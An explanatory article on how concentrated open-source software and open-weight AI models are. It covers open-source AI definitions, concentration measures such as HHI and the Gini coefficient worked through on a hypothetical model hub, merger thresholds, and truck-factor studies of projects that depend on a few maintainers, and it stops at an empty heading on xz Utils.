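# How concentrated are open-source software and open AI models?

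## What is open, and what could still be concentrated

Open-source software has a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share its code. One example is the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, called open-source software a cornerstone of their economies. Developers of artificial intelligence have adopted part of this practice. They train a model and publish the numbers that training produced, and other people then run and alter the model on their own machines. Copying the program or the model costs almost nothing.

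Open-source software and open AI models may still be concentrated, meaning that a few people or projects account for most of the work or use. A single person may review every change to a program that thousands of companies run, and a handful of models may receive most of the downloads. Experts on open technology disagree about whether those few also have power over everyone else.

### How an open-source project works

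A project keeps its files in a repository, a folder that also stores every earlier version. GitHub is the main website for hosting repositories. Each recorded set of changes, called a commit, includes its author's name and the date, as Yue and Nagle explain in *Igniting Innovation* (2025), a study of who contributes to open technology and why. An open project's commit history is public, so anyone can count each author's contributions.

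Projects have quite different customs, but many share a set of roles. Open Source Guides' *Why contribute to open source?*, a handbook for newcomers, lists the author who started the project, the owner who has administrative rights over the repository, the maintainers who set the project's direction and run it, the contributors who have given something to it, and the community of users. To propose a change, a contributor copies the repository, edits the copy and opens a pull request, which asks the maintainers to add the edit to the main version. The maintainers may accept it, ask for revisions, reject it or never reply. A contributor who disagrees with a rejection can fork the project, continuing it independently from a copy of its code, which a customer of a software company cannot do. The open-source licence permits this, and public code without such a licence is not open source.

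Commit counts miss much of the work in open-source projects, such as answering users' questions, sorting bug reports, reviewing code and organising meetings. Open Source Guides describes these jobs as the ones projects most often neglect.

Some projects have their formal home in a non-profit foundation, such as the Linux Foundation, which can hold the project's name and money and set the rules for settling disputes. Others belong to a company, and many belong to whoever started them.

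### How an open model is published and adapted

A model consists of an architecture, its design, and parameters or weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it turns an input into an output. To publish a model, a developer uploads its files to a model hub, a website that hosts models for download. The largest hub, Hugging Face, holds over two million models in repositories with a commit history, much like those of software projects. A user's program downloads the files and runs the model locally. Users who lack the hardware can instead send requests to a company that runs the model for them.

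People adapt models in a different way from software. They seldom send a change back to the original developer for approval. They publish a new model, a derivative, next to the old one, which in turn becomes a base model. Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the documentation for the descriptive file that accompanies a model, gives four relations between a derivative and its base:

- A fine-tune is the result of further training on new data, which shifts the model's own parameters.
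- An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that works on top of the original ones and leaves them as they were.
- A quantized version stores the parameters at lower numerical precision, so that the model needs less memory. Hugging Face encourages developers to upload such versions for users with limited computing power.
- A merge combines two or more existing models into one.

The uploader names the base model in a field of the model card, and the hub infers how the two models are related unless the uploader has stated it. These links form family trees. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps such trees from a snapshot of 1.86 million models. One begins with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and contains 146 derivatives. Eighteen of these derive directly from Granite, five as fine-tunes and thirteen as quantized versions. Only two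 of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, have derivatives of their own, but the tree still reaches five generations. Such trees are probably incomplete, because they depend on what uploaders declare and about a third of the models in the snapshot had no model card.

Intermediaries have emerged between the developers of base models and the people who use them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes them as accounts that compress, convert or adapt other developers' models and republish them. One of the biggest, lmstudio-community, trains no base models, but many users get a base model only in a version repackaged by it or a similar account.

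### Open weights and open-source AI

It is not obvious what "open source" should mean for an AI model. A programmer who has a program's source code has what its author had, but a developer can release a model's weights without the training data and training code used to produce them.

The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the accepted definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in 2024. Under this definition, anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without permission, study it, modify it and share it. These freedoms are of little use without the materials, so the developer must also release the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

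The most disputed part of the definition lets developers describe data they cannot share instead of releasing it. The Open Source Initiative defends this in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* with the example of medical AI, where privacy law forbids passing on patients' records, and argues that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. Purists reply that nobody can independently replicate a model when part of its data is missing. RedMonk, a firm of software industry analysts, finds both positions legitimate in *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* (2026) and thinks no single definition can satisfy both camps.

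The G7 ministers have since proposed a four-step scale. Their definition of "Open Source AI" broadly follows the earlier one, but the Open Source Initiative (2026), which helped draft the text, points out that developers may withhold training data only where sharing it is legally or technically impossible.

| G7 label | Weights and code to run the model | Training code | Training data | Licence |
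| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Yes | Yes | All of it | Open source |
| Open Source AI | Yes | Yes | Yes, or a detailed description of what the developer cannot share | Open source |
| Open Weights AI | Yes | Not required | Not required | Open source |
| Weights Available AI | Yes | Not required | Not required | Restricts use, for example by purpose or country |

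The top two rows are nearly empty among the models that compete for users. RedMonk put half of the 40 downloadable models in its sample of prominent ones in the third row and half in the fourth. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a report from the organisation behind the Firefox browser, found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative asks for. Some models do meet the full standard. When volunteers tried out the Initiative's definition, OLMo, from the research institute AI2, and Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, passed, while Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed. RedMonk left OLMo and Pythia out of its sample because it considered them not competitive enough.

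In everyday use, "open weights" is broader than the G7 label. It covers any model whose parameters people can download, regardless of the licence or what else the developer has disclosed. Mozilla uses "open" this way, and the broad sense suits download statistics because hubs count fully documented and undocumented models alike. Disclosure still matters because a user with only the weights can fine-tune or compress a model but cannot rebuild it. Longpre and colleagues find that disclosure of training data has become rarer.

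### Access rights and control rights

Yue and Nagle distinguish two kinds of rights that people tend to conflate when they call a technology "open". Access rights let people use, copy and modify the technology now, at little or no cost, while control rights let them decide how it will develop. Control can change without affecting access. In 2022, Meta transferred governance of PyTorch, a popular framework for building AI models, to the Linux Foundation, and everyone's right to use the code stayed the same.

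The distinction comes from an economic theory about contracts that cannot cover every future event. Suppose a company spends a year building a product around someone else's framework. No contract can list every decision the framework's owner might make, so the owner may later change course in a way that ruins the investment, or demand something in return for not doing so. Economists call this hold-up. The theory predicts that a company that fears hold-up will invest less in the first place, and that the threat is worse for a company with poor alternatives. Yue and Nagle note that this kind of control can come from informal authority as well as written rules, such as the standing a developer earns through past technical work.

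Models fit the scheme with one complication. Publishing the weights gives others access rights, while the developer still decides what data goes into the next version, what it will refuse to do, and whether anyone outside the company can download it. But anyone who has downloaded the current version controls that copy, and can decide where it runs, what data it receives and when to replace it. When advocates of openness speak of control, they often mean control over a copy, while their critics usually mean control over future versions. Some of their disagreement is about which of the two matters more.

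### Two claims about openness and power

One side holds that free copying spreads power over AI. The strongest form of this argument compares open models with paid access to a provider's model. Hrant Kostanyan, who works on AI governance at the AI company Reflection, writes in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) that three providers account for about 88% of the AI that US enterprises use in production through paid interfaces. Such a provider can raise the price, alter the model or cut a customer off. The developer of an open model can't do any of this to a copy already on the customer's own machine. If the next version is worse or comes with harsher terms, the customer can keep the old one, adapt it, or switch to a rival's. On this view, a large share of downloads reflects popularity and lasts only as long as users are content.

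Mozilla's report adds examples of people whom the market would never have served. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on their phone without a signal. The broadcaster and the farmers own these tools, and no company was offering to rent them anything similar. Much of the industry has endorsed the broader case for openness. An open letter of July 2026, which Microsoft organised, argues that open-weight AI strengthens competition and lets the whole economy share in the benefits. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) counts 235 signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI.

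The other side holds that openness leaves power with those who supply the labour, money, base models and hosting. An open licence lets people copy code and models, but it doesn't provide maintainers, money for training runs, or servers and chips. Longpre and colleagues read earlier studies of open AI as showing that openness alone does not distribute power, because computing resources, data and expertise create hierarchies within open AI too. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) warns that when a developer withholds data and code, its design decisions become the defaults for everyone who builds on the model. On this view, users are free to leave, but in practice they will switch only to something made by another well-funded developer.

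This side has some historical support. Kelkar (2026), in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot*, argues that the open-source movement set out to free the computer user and ended up freeing developers. Some signatories of the July letter also stand to gain. AI News observes that Nvidia, IBM and Dell, for example, sell more computing equipment and services when more models are in circulation, whichever laboratory made them. This does not make the letter wrong, but it means that a company can give up control of one layer and earn more from another.

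According to the Open Source Initiative, about 200 models, or 0.01% of those on Hugging Face, receive nearly half of all downloads. Defenders of free copying and their critics can both accept these figures. Defenders stress that anyone may drop these models tomorrow, while critics stress that millions of people have inherited the design decisions in them. The disagreement is largely about how hard it would be to stop using them. Forking a small program may take one competent person a few evenings. Replacing a large base model from scratch takes a training run that few organisations can pay for, though a user with several good open models to choose from can switch to another instead.

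### Where concentration can sit

"Is open AI concentrated?" has no single answer, because there are at least eight things that a few holders might have most of.

| Place | What to ask |
| --- | --- |
| People | How many individuals do most of the work on a project? |
| Employers | How many organisations pay those individuals' wages? |
| Funders | Who provides the grants, donations and sponsorship? |
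| Decision rights | Who can accept a change, set the direction or alter the licence? |
| Downloads | How many models or developers receive most of them? |
| Base models | From how many originals do the derivatives descend? |
| Hosts | How many websites store the files, and how many companies run the models for others? |
| Chips | How many manufacturers make the processors that the models need? |

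A finding about one of these places does not settle the others. A project with forty active contributors can look spread out even if thirty-five of them work for the same company. Whether that company has the last word on changes depends on the project's rules. The two counts that a hub publishes side by side can also have different leaders. In the snapshot that Laufer and colleagues took, the model with the most recorded children, meaning models that developers built from it, was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator. The most downloaded was a small classifier that detects explicit pictures. It probably has the most downloads because websites use it to screen uploads automatically, and those websites could keep running their copies if its developer stopped work on it.

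## Choosing a measure of concentration

Downloads are the easiest of these to quantify, so consider a hypothetical model hub with 106 developers. One developer receives 40% of all downloads, another receives 20%, four receive 5% each, and the remaining hundred receive 0.2% each. Whether this hub looks concentrated depends partly on the measure, because each common measure reflects a different part of the distribution.

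### Top-k share

The top-k share is the sum of the shares of the k largest holders. Here the top-2 share is 40% + 20% = 60%, and the top-6 share is 80%. This measure suits questions about a few identifiable holders, such as how much of the hub's use would be affected if the two leading developers tightened their licences. It also needs only the leaders' figures and the total.

The choice of k in a top-k share is arbitrary, and the result is the same however the leaders' combined share is divided among them. The top-2 share is 60% whether the two leaders have 30% each or 55% and 5%.

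Some studies report the share held by the top 1% or 5% of holders instead of by a fixed number of holders, and readers can easily confuse the two. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) counts how often image-generation services used each of 874 adapters. The five most popular adapters account for 19.7% of use, while the top 5%, about 44 adapters, account for 53.5%.

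### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) takes every holder's share, squares it and adds up the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

| Group | Calculation | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest developer | 0.40² | 0.1600 |
| Second largest | 0.20² | 0.0400 |
| Four with 5% | 4 × 0.05² | 0.0100 |
| Hundred with 0.2% | 100 × 0.002² | 0.0004 |
| Total | | 0.2104 |

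An HHI of 0.210 means that two downloads picked at random have a 21% chance of coming from the same developer. Its inverse, about 4.8, is called the effective number of equal holders. A hub with 4.8 equally popular developers would have the same HHI. This number is a convenient way to state the index, but it doesn't mean that the hub has about five developers of similar size.

Because HHI squares each developer's share, it gives the largest developers most of the weight. The leader has 40% of downloads and contributes 76% of the index. The hundred small developers together have as many downloads as the second-largest developer but contribute only 0.2% of the index. HHI is therefore a good guide to how far a hub depends on its biggest developers, but it is nearly useless for showing whether newcomers attract any users.

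### The Gini coefficient

The Gini coefficient measures how far the whole distribution is from equality. It is calculated from a curve showing the share of all downloads held by the least-downloaded 10% of developers, the least-downloaded 20%, and so on. If all developers had equal shares, the curve would be a straight diagonal. In the example it lies far below the diagonal, because the bottom 94% of developers hold only 20% of downloads. *Collaboration in computer science* (2010), a study of co-authorship, defines the coefficient as the area between the curve and the diagonal, divided by the area that maximum concentration would produce.

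With n holders, sorted so that x₁ is the smallest share and xₙ the largest, the formula is:

G = 2 × (1·x₁ + 2·x₂ + … + n·xₙ) / n − (n + 1) / n

The hundred small developers occupy ranks 1 to 100, which add up to 5,050, and contribute 5,050 × 0.002 = 10.1 to the bracket. The four developers with 5% each occupy ranks 101 to 104, which add up to 410, and contribute 410 × 0.05 = 20.5. The second largest developer contributes 105 × 0.2 = 21, and the largest contributes 106 × 0.4 = 42.4. The bracket therefore totals 94, so G = 188/106 − 107/106 = 81/106, or 0.76.

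A Gini coefficient can be high even when no single holder is large. Suppose another hub also has 106 developers, of whom 25 share the downloads equally and 81 have none. Its Gini coefficient is again 81/106, but its two largest developers together have 8% of the downloads. *What drives mutual fund asset concentration?* (2008) warns against using the coefficient for this reason when the question is about the largest holders. The coefficient depends on the middle of the distribution as well as the top, so it can be lower for a distribution whose largest holders have bigger shares.

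### Hubs full of unused uploads

If 900 people now open accounts on the first hub and upload models that nobody downloads, every existing developer keeps the same share. HHI stays at 0.210, since 900 × 0² = 0. For the Gini coefficient, each existing developer moves up 900 ranks, so the bracket grows from 94 to 994 and G becomes 1,988/1,006 − 1,007/1,006 = 981/1,006, or 0.975.

| Measure | Original hub | With 900 unused accounts | 25 equal developers, 81 unused accounts |
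| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top-2 share | 60% | 60% | 8% |
| Share of the top 1% | 40% (1 account) | 81% (10 accounts) | 4% (1 account) |
| HHI | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.040 |
| Effective number | 4.8 | 4.8 | 25 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.76 | 0.975 | 0.76 |

The share of the top 1% doubles for a similar reason. The top 1% is one account when there are 106 accounts and ten when there are 1,006.

Osborne, Ding and Kirk (2024), in *The AI Community Building the Future?*, examined 348,181 models on Hugging Face and found that over 70% had no downloads, while 1% accounted for 99% of downloads. The unused models alone would make the Gini coefficient at least 0.70, even if all the others were downloaded equally often. The top 1%'s share of downloads makes it at least 0.98. But that 1% is about 3,500 models, and if they were equally popular, the effective number of models would be about the same. They are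 surely not equally popular, but a Gini coefficient of 0.98 can't distinguish that case from one in which a single model has nearly all the downloads.

Leaving out little-used models is a common remedy. Longpre and colleagues drop models with fewer than 200 downloads, which shrinks their data from 1.88 million models to 851,000 but keeps 97.6% of downloads. Dropping them raises HHI by at most 5%, because the remaining shares grow only slightly. It can change the Gini coefficient much more, so a published Gini coefficient is hard to interpret without the cut-off and the number of holders. The coefficient works better where the population is fixed and every member belongs in it, for example when measuring how evenly a foundation's member companies share its costs.

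### Who counts as one holder

All of these figures treat each developer's account as one holder, but an analyst could equally count individual models, companies or countries. Suppose the leading developer's 40% comes from eight models with 5% each, and every other developer has one model. Suppose also that one company owns the second-largest account and two of the accounts with 5%. Finally, suppose the leader and half of the small developers are in country A, the second-largest account and all four accounts with 5% are in country B, and the remaining small developers are in country C.

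| Unit | Largest shares | Top-2 share | HHI | Effective number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | 20%, 5% | 25% | 0.070 | 14.2 |
| Developer account | 40%, 20% | 60% | 0.210 | 4.8 |
| Company | 40%, 30% | 70% | 0.255 | 3.9 |
| Country | 50%, 40% | 90% | 0.420 | 2.4 |

The same downloads give an effective number of 14 or 2, depending on how they are grouped. Merging units can only raise HHI, because combining shares a and b replaces a² + b² with (a + b)², which is larger by 2ab. Longpre and colleagues' download totals for 2020 to 2025 also show higher shares for bigger units. The most downloaded model has 2.9% of downloads, the leading developer 6.5% and the United States 27.5%.

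The sensible unit for measuring concentration depends on the risk. A hidden flaw in one set of weights affects that model's users, so the unit should be the model. When the risk is a decision, the unit should be whoever could make it. The developer or the company that owns the account could change a licence, and a government could ban exports.

Some categories are not holders, such as "unaffiliated user", which comes first in the same national ranking with 38.7%. Counting this row as a country adds 0.15 to HHI, about twice as much as the United States does, but counting the many individuals behind it separately adds very little.

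Derivatives also make it unclear who should get credit for a download. Suppose the account with 20% is an intermediary that only compresses the leading developer's models. Crediting each download to the uploader gives an HHI of 0.210. Crediting it to the developer of the base model gives that developer 60% and raises the HHI to 0.370, equivalent to 2.7 equal holders. Longpre and colleagues call the second method recursive model attribution. They trace a model's declared parents back to a model with no known parent, taking the first parent listed when there are several. They consider both methods valid. The choice depends on whether the analyst wants to measure who trained the original model or who supplies the files.

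### Where the market ends

Models on a hub do very different jobs, so shares of total downloads are a poor measure of how much choice users have. The most downloaded model in Laufer and colleagues' count was a classifier for explicit pictures, which is no substitute for a language model.

Suppose the leading developer on the invented hub makes only classifiers and everyone else makes language models. Counting only language models removes the leader, and HHI falls from 0.210 to 0.140. If instead only the leader and two of the developers with 5% make language models, their shares of that market are 80%, 10% and 10%, and HHI rises to 0.66. Restricting the market can therefore raise or lower HHI, and finding out which requires doing the calculation.

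A model's age also matters because software often keeps downloading an old model automatically, long after people have stopped choosing it. If three-quarters of the leader's downloads are of this kind and the analyst excludes them, the second developer becomes the largest with 29%, and HHI drops to 0.123. Longpre and colleagues count a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time, and they repeat the analysis with a six-month limit and with no limit. Without a limit, older models for classifying and searching text and images have visibly more weight. Concentration falls at first and rises again in 2025 in all three versions, which makes this trend more credible than any single estimate of the level of concentration.

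### What to compare a skewed result with

Downloads, citations and app sales are nearly always skewed, so a high concentration figure means little without a comparison. The safest comparison is usually with the same hub at an earlier date, because its method of counting downloads is more likely to be the same. Even then, an influx of unused uploads will raise the hub's Gini coefficient without changing its leaders' shares.

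Comparisons with other open ecosystems should use populations defined the same way. The study of image adapters reports a Gini coefficient of 0.749, compared with 0.98 or more on Hugging Face, but each of its 874 adapters had at least one recorded use. If unused adapters made up 70% of the population, as unused models did on Hugging Face, the same pattern of use would give a coefficient of 0.925, so most of the apparent gap comes from whether unused items are counted.

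A developer's share also depends on whether closed models are counted. Longpre and colleagues cite an estimate by Nagle and Yue that closed models have 80% of usage and 95% of revenue. If open models have the remaining 20% of usage, a developer with 40% of open usage has 8% of all usage. The 8% figure is probably the better starting point for concerns about power over AI in general, while the 40% figure is better for studying dependence among people who need open weights.

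The last comparison is with a market that can become concentrated without anyone doing anything wrong. A model that already has many users gets more tutorials and a higher place in rankings, which bring it more users. Social scientists call this cumulative advantage. Pólya's urn, a standard result in probability, shows how large the effect can be. Suppose two identical models start with one download each, and each new user picks between them with probabilities equal to their current shares of downloads. In the long run, the first model's share is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%, so half the time one of the two ends up with more than three-quarters of all downloads purely through early luck.

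*The Economics of Builder Saturation in Digital Markets* (2026) simulates a market with both quality differences and this kind of reinforcement, and compares the outcome with Apple's App Store.

| Strength of reinforcement (α) | Top 1% share | Gini coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (quality differences only) | 9.2% | 0.47 |
| 0.3 | 31.4% | 0.72 |
| 0.6 | 68.7% | 0.91 |
| 0.8 | 89.3% | 0.97 |
| App Store, observed | about 70% | above 0.90 |

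Differences in quality alone produce a fairly mild skew, and reinforcement can account for the rest without any misconduct. The simulation does not show that reinforcement caused the skew in the App Store, because 0.6 is simply the value that fits. A slightly higher or lower value would match a quite different market, so cumulative advantage can explain almost any degree of skew unless its strength is measured independently. Nor does it indicate how harmful concentration is, since users who depend on one model are in the same position whether it won by luck or by misconduct.

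Analysts sometimes look for cumulative advantage in the shape of the distribution. They plot size against rank on logarithmic scales and take a straight line as a sign of a power law, which cumulative advantage often produces. This is weak evidence. For the 874 image adapters, a formal test rejected a power law over the full range (p = 0.003), and only the 154 most used were compatible with one. In *Collaboration in computer science*, the power-law part of one co-authorship network covered 178 scholars, 0.05% of the total.

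### Thresholds from competition law

Competition authorities use official HHI levels to decide which mergers deserve scrutiny. They look at both the total and the change a merger would cause, which is 2ab for companies with shares a and b. They calculate the index from percentages rather than fractions, so their scale runs to 10,000 and the invented hub scores 2,104.

The US levels come from *Guideline 1* of the merger guidelines that the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission issued in 2023. The EU levels come from the European Commission's 2004 guidelines.

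| Authority | After the merger | Change in HHI | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US | HHI above 1,800 | Above 100 | Authorities presume harm, and the companies may rebut this |
| US | Merged company's share above 30% | Above 100 | Same presumption |
| EU | HHI below 1,000 | Any | Concerns unlikely |
| EU | HHI from 1,000 to 2,000 | Below 250 | Concerns unlikely |
| EU | HHI above 2,000 | Below 150 | Concerns unlikely |

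The Trump administration kept the US levels. As chairman of the trade commission, Ferguson (2025) told staff in the memorandum *Merger Guidelines* that the 2023 text remained in effect. The European Commission adopted new guidelines on 7 December 2026 for mergers notified after 1 January 2027, according to EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026). The April draft kept the first two EU rows of the table. It replaced the third with a combined share below 50% and a change below 150, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *Competitiveness, resilience and sustainability at forefront of EU's draft merger guidelines*.

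These levels are partly a matter of judgement. If the developer with 20% bought one with 5%, HHI would rise by 2 × 20 × 5 = 200, to 2,304. The merger would exceed the current US levels, which also applied from 1982 to 2010, but not those in the 2010 guidelines, which were a total of 2,500 and a rise of 200 (Congressional Research Service, 2024).

Antitrust thresholds for concentration transfer poorly to free goods, partly because most concentration on a hub has nothing to do with mergers. A developer whose share grows from 5% to 40% because people like its model has not bought out a competitor, and the US presumption applies only to mergers between competitors. Download shares also measure something different from sales shares. A company's share of sales reflects what customers gave up to buy from it, whereas someone can download ten free models in an afternoon and keep only one. Longpre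 and colleagues wrote of "market power" in the first version of their study. In a later version they use "usage share" instead and caution against reading download shares as commercial value.

Even defining the market is harder. Authorities often ask whether customers would switch if a sole supplier raised its price by, say, 5%, but that test doesn't work when the price is zero. An analyst of open models has to ask instead whether users would leave over a worse licence or a weaker new version, and there is much less experience in measuring that. Where shares are hard to measure, or a gap separates the main competitors from the rest, the US guidelines offer the simpler method of counting the significant competitors. On the invented hub, that count is two or six, depending on whether a 5% share is significant.

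A low score can also mislead. If all 106 developers had equal shares, HHI would be 94 on the authorities' scale, far below any level of concern, but the company that runs the hub could still remove any of them.

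## Counting the people a project depends on

A company deciding whether to build on an open project usually wants to know how few people could leave before the project got into serious trouble. Developers call this number the truck factor or bus factor, after the idea that a truck or bus might hit those people. The worry predates the term. In 1994 an employee of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked the mailing list of Python, then a young programming language, whether it would survive without its creator, Guido van Rossum. People at a meeting had just objected to using Python for that reason.

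### Calculating a truck factor

Nobody keeps a register of who understands a program, so researchers infer it from the commit history. Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, devised the method behind the largest later studies. They list the source files in the current version, leave out libraries copied from elsewhere, merge the different names and addresses that one person has used, and trace each file's changes back to its creation. They then score every developer's authorship of every file:

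Degree of authorship = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise. DL is the number of changes the developer made to it, and AC is the number everyone else made. The weights come from earlier experiments on other software. A developer counts as an author if their score is at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the highest score for that file, so one file can have several authors. "Author" here means somebody who could probably maintain the file.

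Suppose three people have worked on a file.

| Developer | Created it | Own changes | Others' changes | Score | Relative to top score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | Yes | 5 | 12 | 4.39 | 100% |
| Ben | No | 10 | 7 | 4.27 | 97% |
| Chloe | No | 2 | 15 | 2.73 | 62% |

Ana and Ben are authors and Chloe is not. Ben has changed the file twice as often as Ana but scores slightly lower, because creating a file counts as much as 6.7 changes (1.098 / 0.164).

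The second stage removes people one at a time. Say the project has ten files, and Ana is an author of files 1 to 6, Ben of files 5 to 8, and Chloe of files 9 and 10. The algorithm keeps removing whoever has the most files until fewer than half the files still have an author.

| Step | Files that still have an author |
| --- | --- |
| Start | 10 of 10 |
| Remove Ana | 6 of 10 |
| Remove Ben | 2 of 10 |

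The truck factor is 2. If Ben had done slightly less work on files 5 and 6, Ana would have been their only author. Her departure would then have left only four files with an author, and the truck factor would have been 1.

The truck factor also depends heavily on which files are counted. Suppose twenty volunteers each add one file with a translation of the program's menus. After Ana, Ben and Chloe leave, 20 of the 30 files still have an author, so six translators would have to leave too. The truck factor is now 9, although the same few people understand the program itself. Avelino and colleagues found this effect in Homebrew, which installs software on Macs and lets anyone contribute an installation recipe. Its truck factor was 250 with the recipes and 2 without them.

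### What developers think of the estimates

The 2016 study applied the method to 133 popular GitHub projects in six groups of programming languages. It excluded projects with few developers, commits or files. The truck factor was 1 in 45 of the projects (34%) and 2 in another 42 (31%). At least three quarters of the projects scored 4 or lower. The Linux kernel had the highest score, 57, even without the code for hardware drivers. Git, the program that records most projects' commits, scored 12.

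The researchers then posted their results on the projects' own discussion pages and got usable replies from 62 projects. They asked whether losing the developers on the list would put the project in trouble. Developers of 24 projects agreed, 6 partly agreed, 27 disagreed and 5 gave unclear replies. Developers of 21 of the 27 projects that disagreed said that others could take over. Two of these projects had already lost the only developer on the list and carried on, though one left some problems unsolved for a long time before a volunteer stepped in. Developers of a third project, an Android app that GitHub had stopped maintaining, had agreed with the estimate, and the project was almost inactive.

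These replies are weaker evidence against the estimates than they look, because core developers have a reputation to protect and most were predicting the effects of a loss they had not experienced. But developers of nine projects did find a real fault in the method. They rejected the list of main developers, mostly because people on it had moved on. The formula makes such outdated lists almost inevitable. If Ana stops work after her five changes and Ben alone continues, he must change her file 19 times before she no longer counts as an author.

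Commits also leave out people who guide a project without writing much code. *Bus Factor In Practice* (Jabrayilzade, Tüzün and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier comparison of 35 open projects. In a third of them, some key engineers contributed through work that the repository did not record. The paper's own algorithm extends an earlier one to include code reviews and meetings, and it gives recent work more weight. In tests on 13 projects at the software company JetBrains, it matched the engineers' own answers only slightly better than the earlier algorithm did. Few open projects keep comparable records of meetings.

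A published bus factor is of little use without its algorithm, because different algorithms can give very different results for the same project. Lisan and Norris (2024), in *Guiding Effort Allocation in Open-Source Software Projects Using Bus Factor Analysis*, report four bus factors for Hypre, a mathematical library with 34 contributors: 5 from commits, 10 from lines changed, 12 from a measure of how much the text changed, and 29 from who last edited each line. Hypre's developers named 17 key people and thought the project could lose 3. The figures differ partly because the methods count different things. The method behind the three lower figures counts everyone with at least half of an equal share of the knowledge, so it measures how many experts the project has rather than the smallest loss that would damage it. The 29 is probably too high because Lisan and Norris, to save time, tried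 ten random groups of departing contributors at each size instead of the original thousand.

### When every key developer leaves

*On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) examines what happens when a project loses the developers it depends on. It tracks the truck factors of 1,932 popular GitHub projects year by year. At the end of the period, 57% had a truck factor of 1. In 315 projects (16%), all the truck-factor developers had left, meaning that each had made their last commit at least a year before the project's latest one. Of these 315 projects, 128 (41%) survived, meaning that someone new then joined the truck-factor group.

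A single new developer was responsible for the recovery in 86% of the surviving projects, and 64% of the recoveries came within a year. Many of these developers were users with a problem to solve. Of the 32 who explained their motives, 17 were using the project themselves. The obstacle they mentioned most often was lack of time, followed by difficulty getting permission to change the main repository, sometimes because the people who could have given it had left.

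Some of the departures were probably long breaks, since 18% of truck-factor developers had at some point gone more than a year between commits and then returned. The survival rate may also be too low, because the authorship formula is slow to count successors as authors. The 187 projects that did not survive by this definition still received a median of 126 commits after losing those developers. But the researchers had excluded projects whose owners openly described them as unmaintained, which removed some clear failures from the sample.

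Five years later, *Myth* (Nourry, Kondo and colleagues, 2024) repeated the exercise on 36,464 projects, most of them much less popular. Its full title calls it a myth that losing core developers is a critical issue for open-source communities. About 90% of the projects had lost all their key developers at least once, and 27% of those had attracted a new one. This hardly supports the title, since nearly three-quarters of the affected projects did not recover. It does support the more modest claim that such losses are normal in open source, especially in a project's first three years.

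The jump from 16% to 90% comes partly from different definitions. The 2019 study counts a departure only if somebody else was still committing a year later, so it doesn't treat a project where everyone stopped at once as abandoned. Nourry and colleagues count any developer who made no commits for a year as having left, which seems to bring in projects that went quiet. They also set a lower minimum for inclusion, 20 stars (users' bookmarks) and ten contributors, and small projects have fewer people who could take over.

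Neither study establishes how much harm the losses did. Jabrayilzade and colleagues point out that a project may stall because nobody needs it any more. An analyst has to weight projects by use, because a single library with one tired maintainer and millions of users is a serious risk, while a thousand forgotten experiments can disappear without consequence.

### The 5% who create 96% of the value

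*The Value of Open Source Software*, a 2024 Harvard Business School working paper by Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou, found that 5% of developers, about 3,000 people, create 96% of open-source software's value to the companies that use it. According to The Decoder's *Study*, the figure is based on two datasets, one recording open code inside companies' products and the other recording open code on their websites.

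The researchers first estimate the cost of rewriting each package, using a standard costing formula and, according to heise online's *Harvard study*, wages from the 30 countries that use GitHub most. Rewriting every package once would cost $4.15 billion. They then multiply each package's cost by the number of companies that use it, as if each company had to write its own copy. This gives $8.8 trillion, and the 96% is a share of that total.

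Chad Whitacre, then at the software company Sentry, rejects the second step. Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”*, argues that if free software vanished, companies would not all rebuild the same package, because somebody would write it once and sell it to them. Under that assumption, an appendix to the working paper estimates the value at $177 million. His objection is a good one against the $8.8 trillion estimate, but it weakens the finding about concentration much less. When each package counts only once, 5% of developers still account for more than 93% of the value. Uncertainty about wages affects that finding even less. The Linux Foundation's *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* gives a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion for the value to companies, but a uniform change in wages changes every package's value by the same proportion,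 so the shares stay the same.

The finding has other weaknesses. If 3,000 people are 5%, the study covers about 60,000 developers, many of whom may have done very little. In one library from the 2016 truck-factor study, 27 of 61 contributors had each changed a single line. Counting casual contributors raises the top 5%'s share, just as counting unused uploads does on a model hub. The programming language Go also accounts for more than $5 trillion of the $8.8 trillion, over four times as much as JavaScript in second place, though Whitacre notes that Go was not among GitHub's ten most used languages. The 96% could depend a good deal on how the data captured Go packages.

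Even taken at face value, 3,000 people are far too many for any one of them to hold much of the total. More worryingly, Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou find that the group's large share comes partly from the same people contributing to many repositories, as well as from a few very valuable repositories. A truck factor calculated one project at a time misses this overlap. If the same three developers look after forty libraries, each library has a truck factor of up to 3, but losing those three would affect all forty at once.

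### One maintainer and xz Utils

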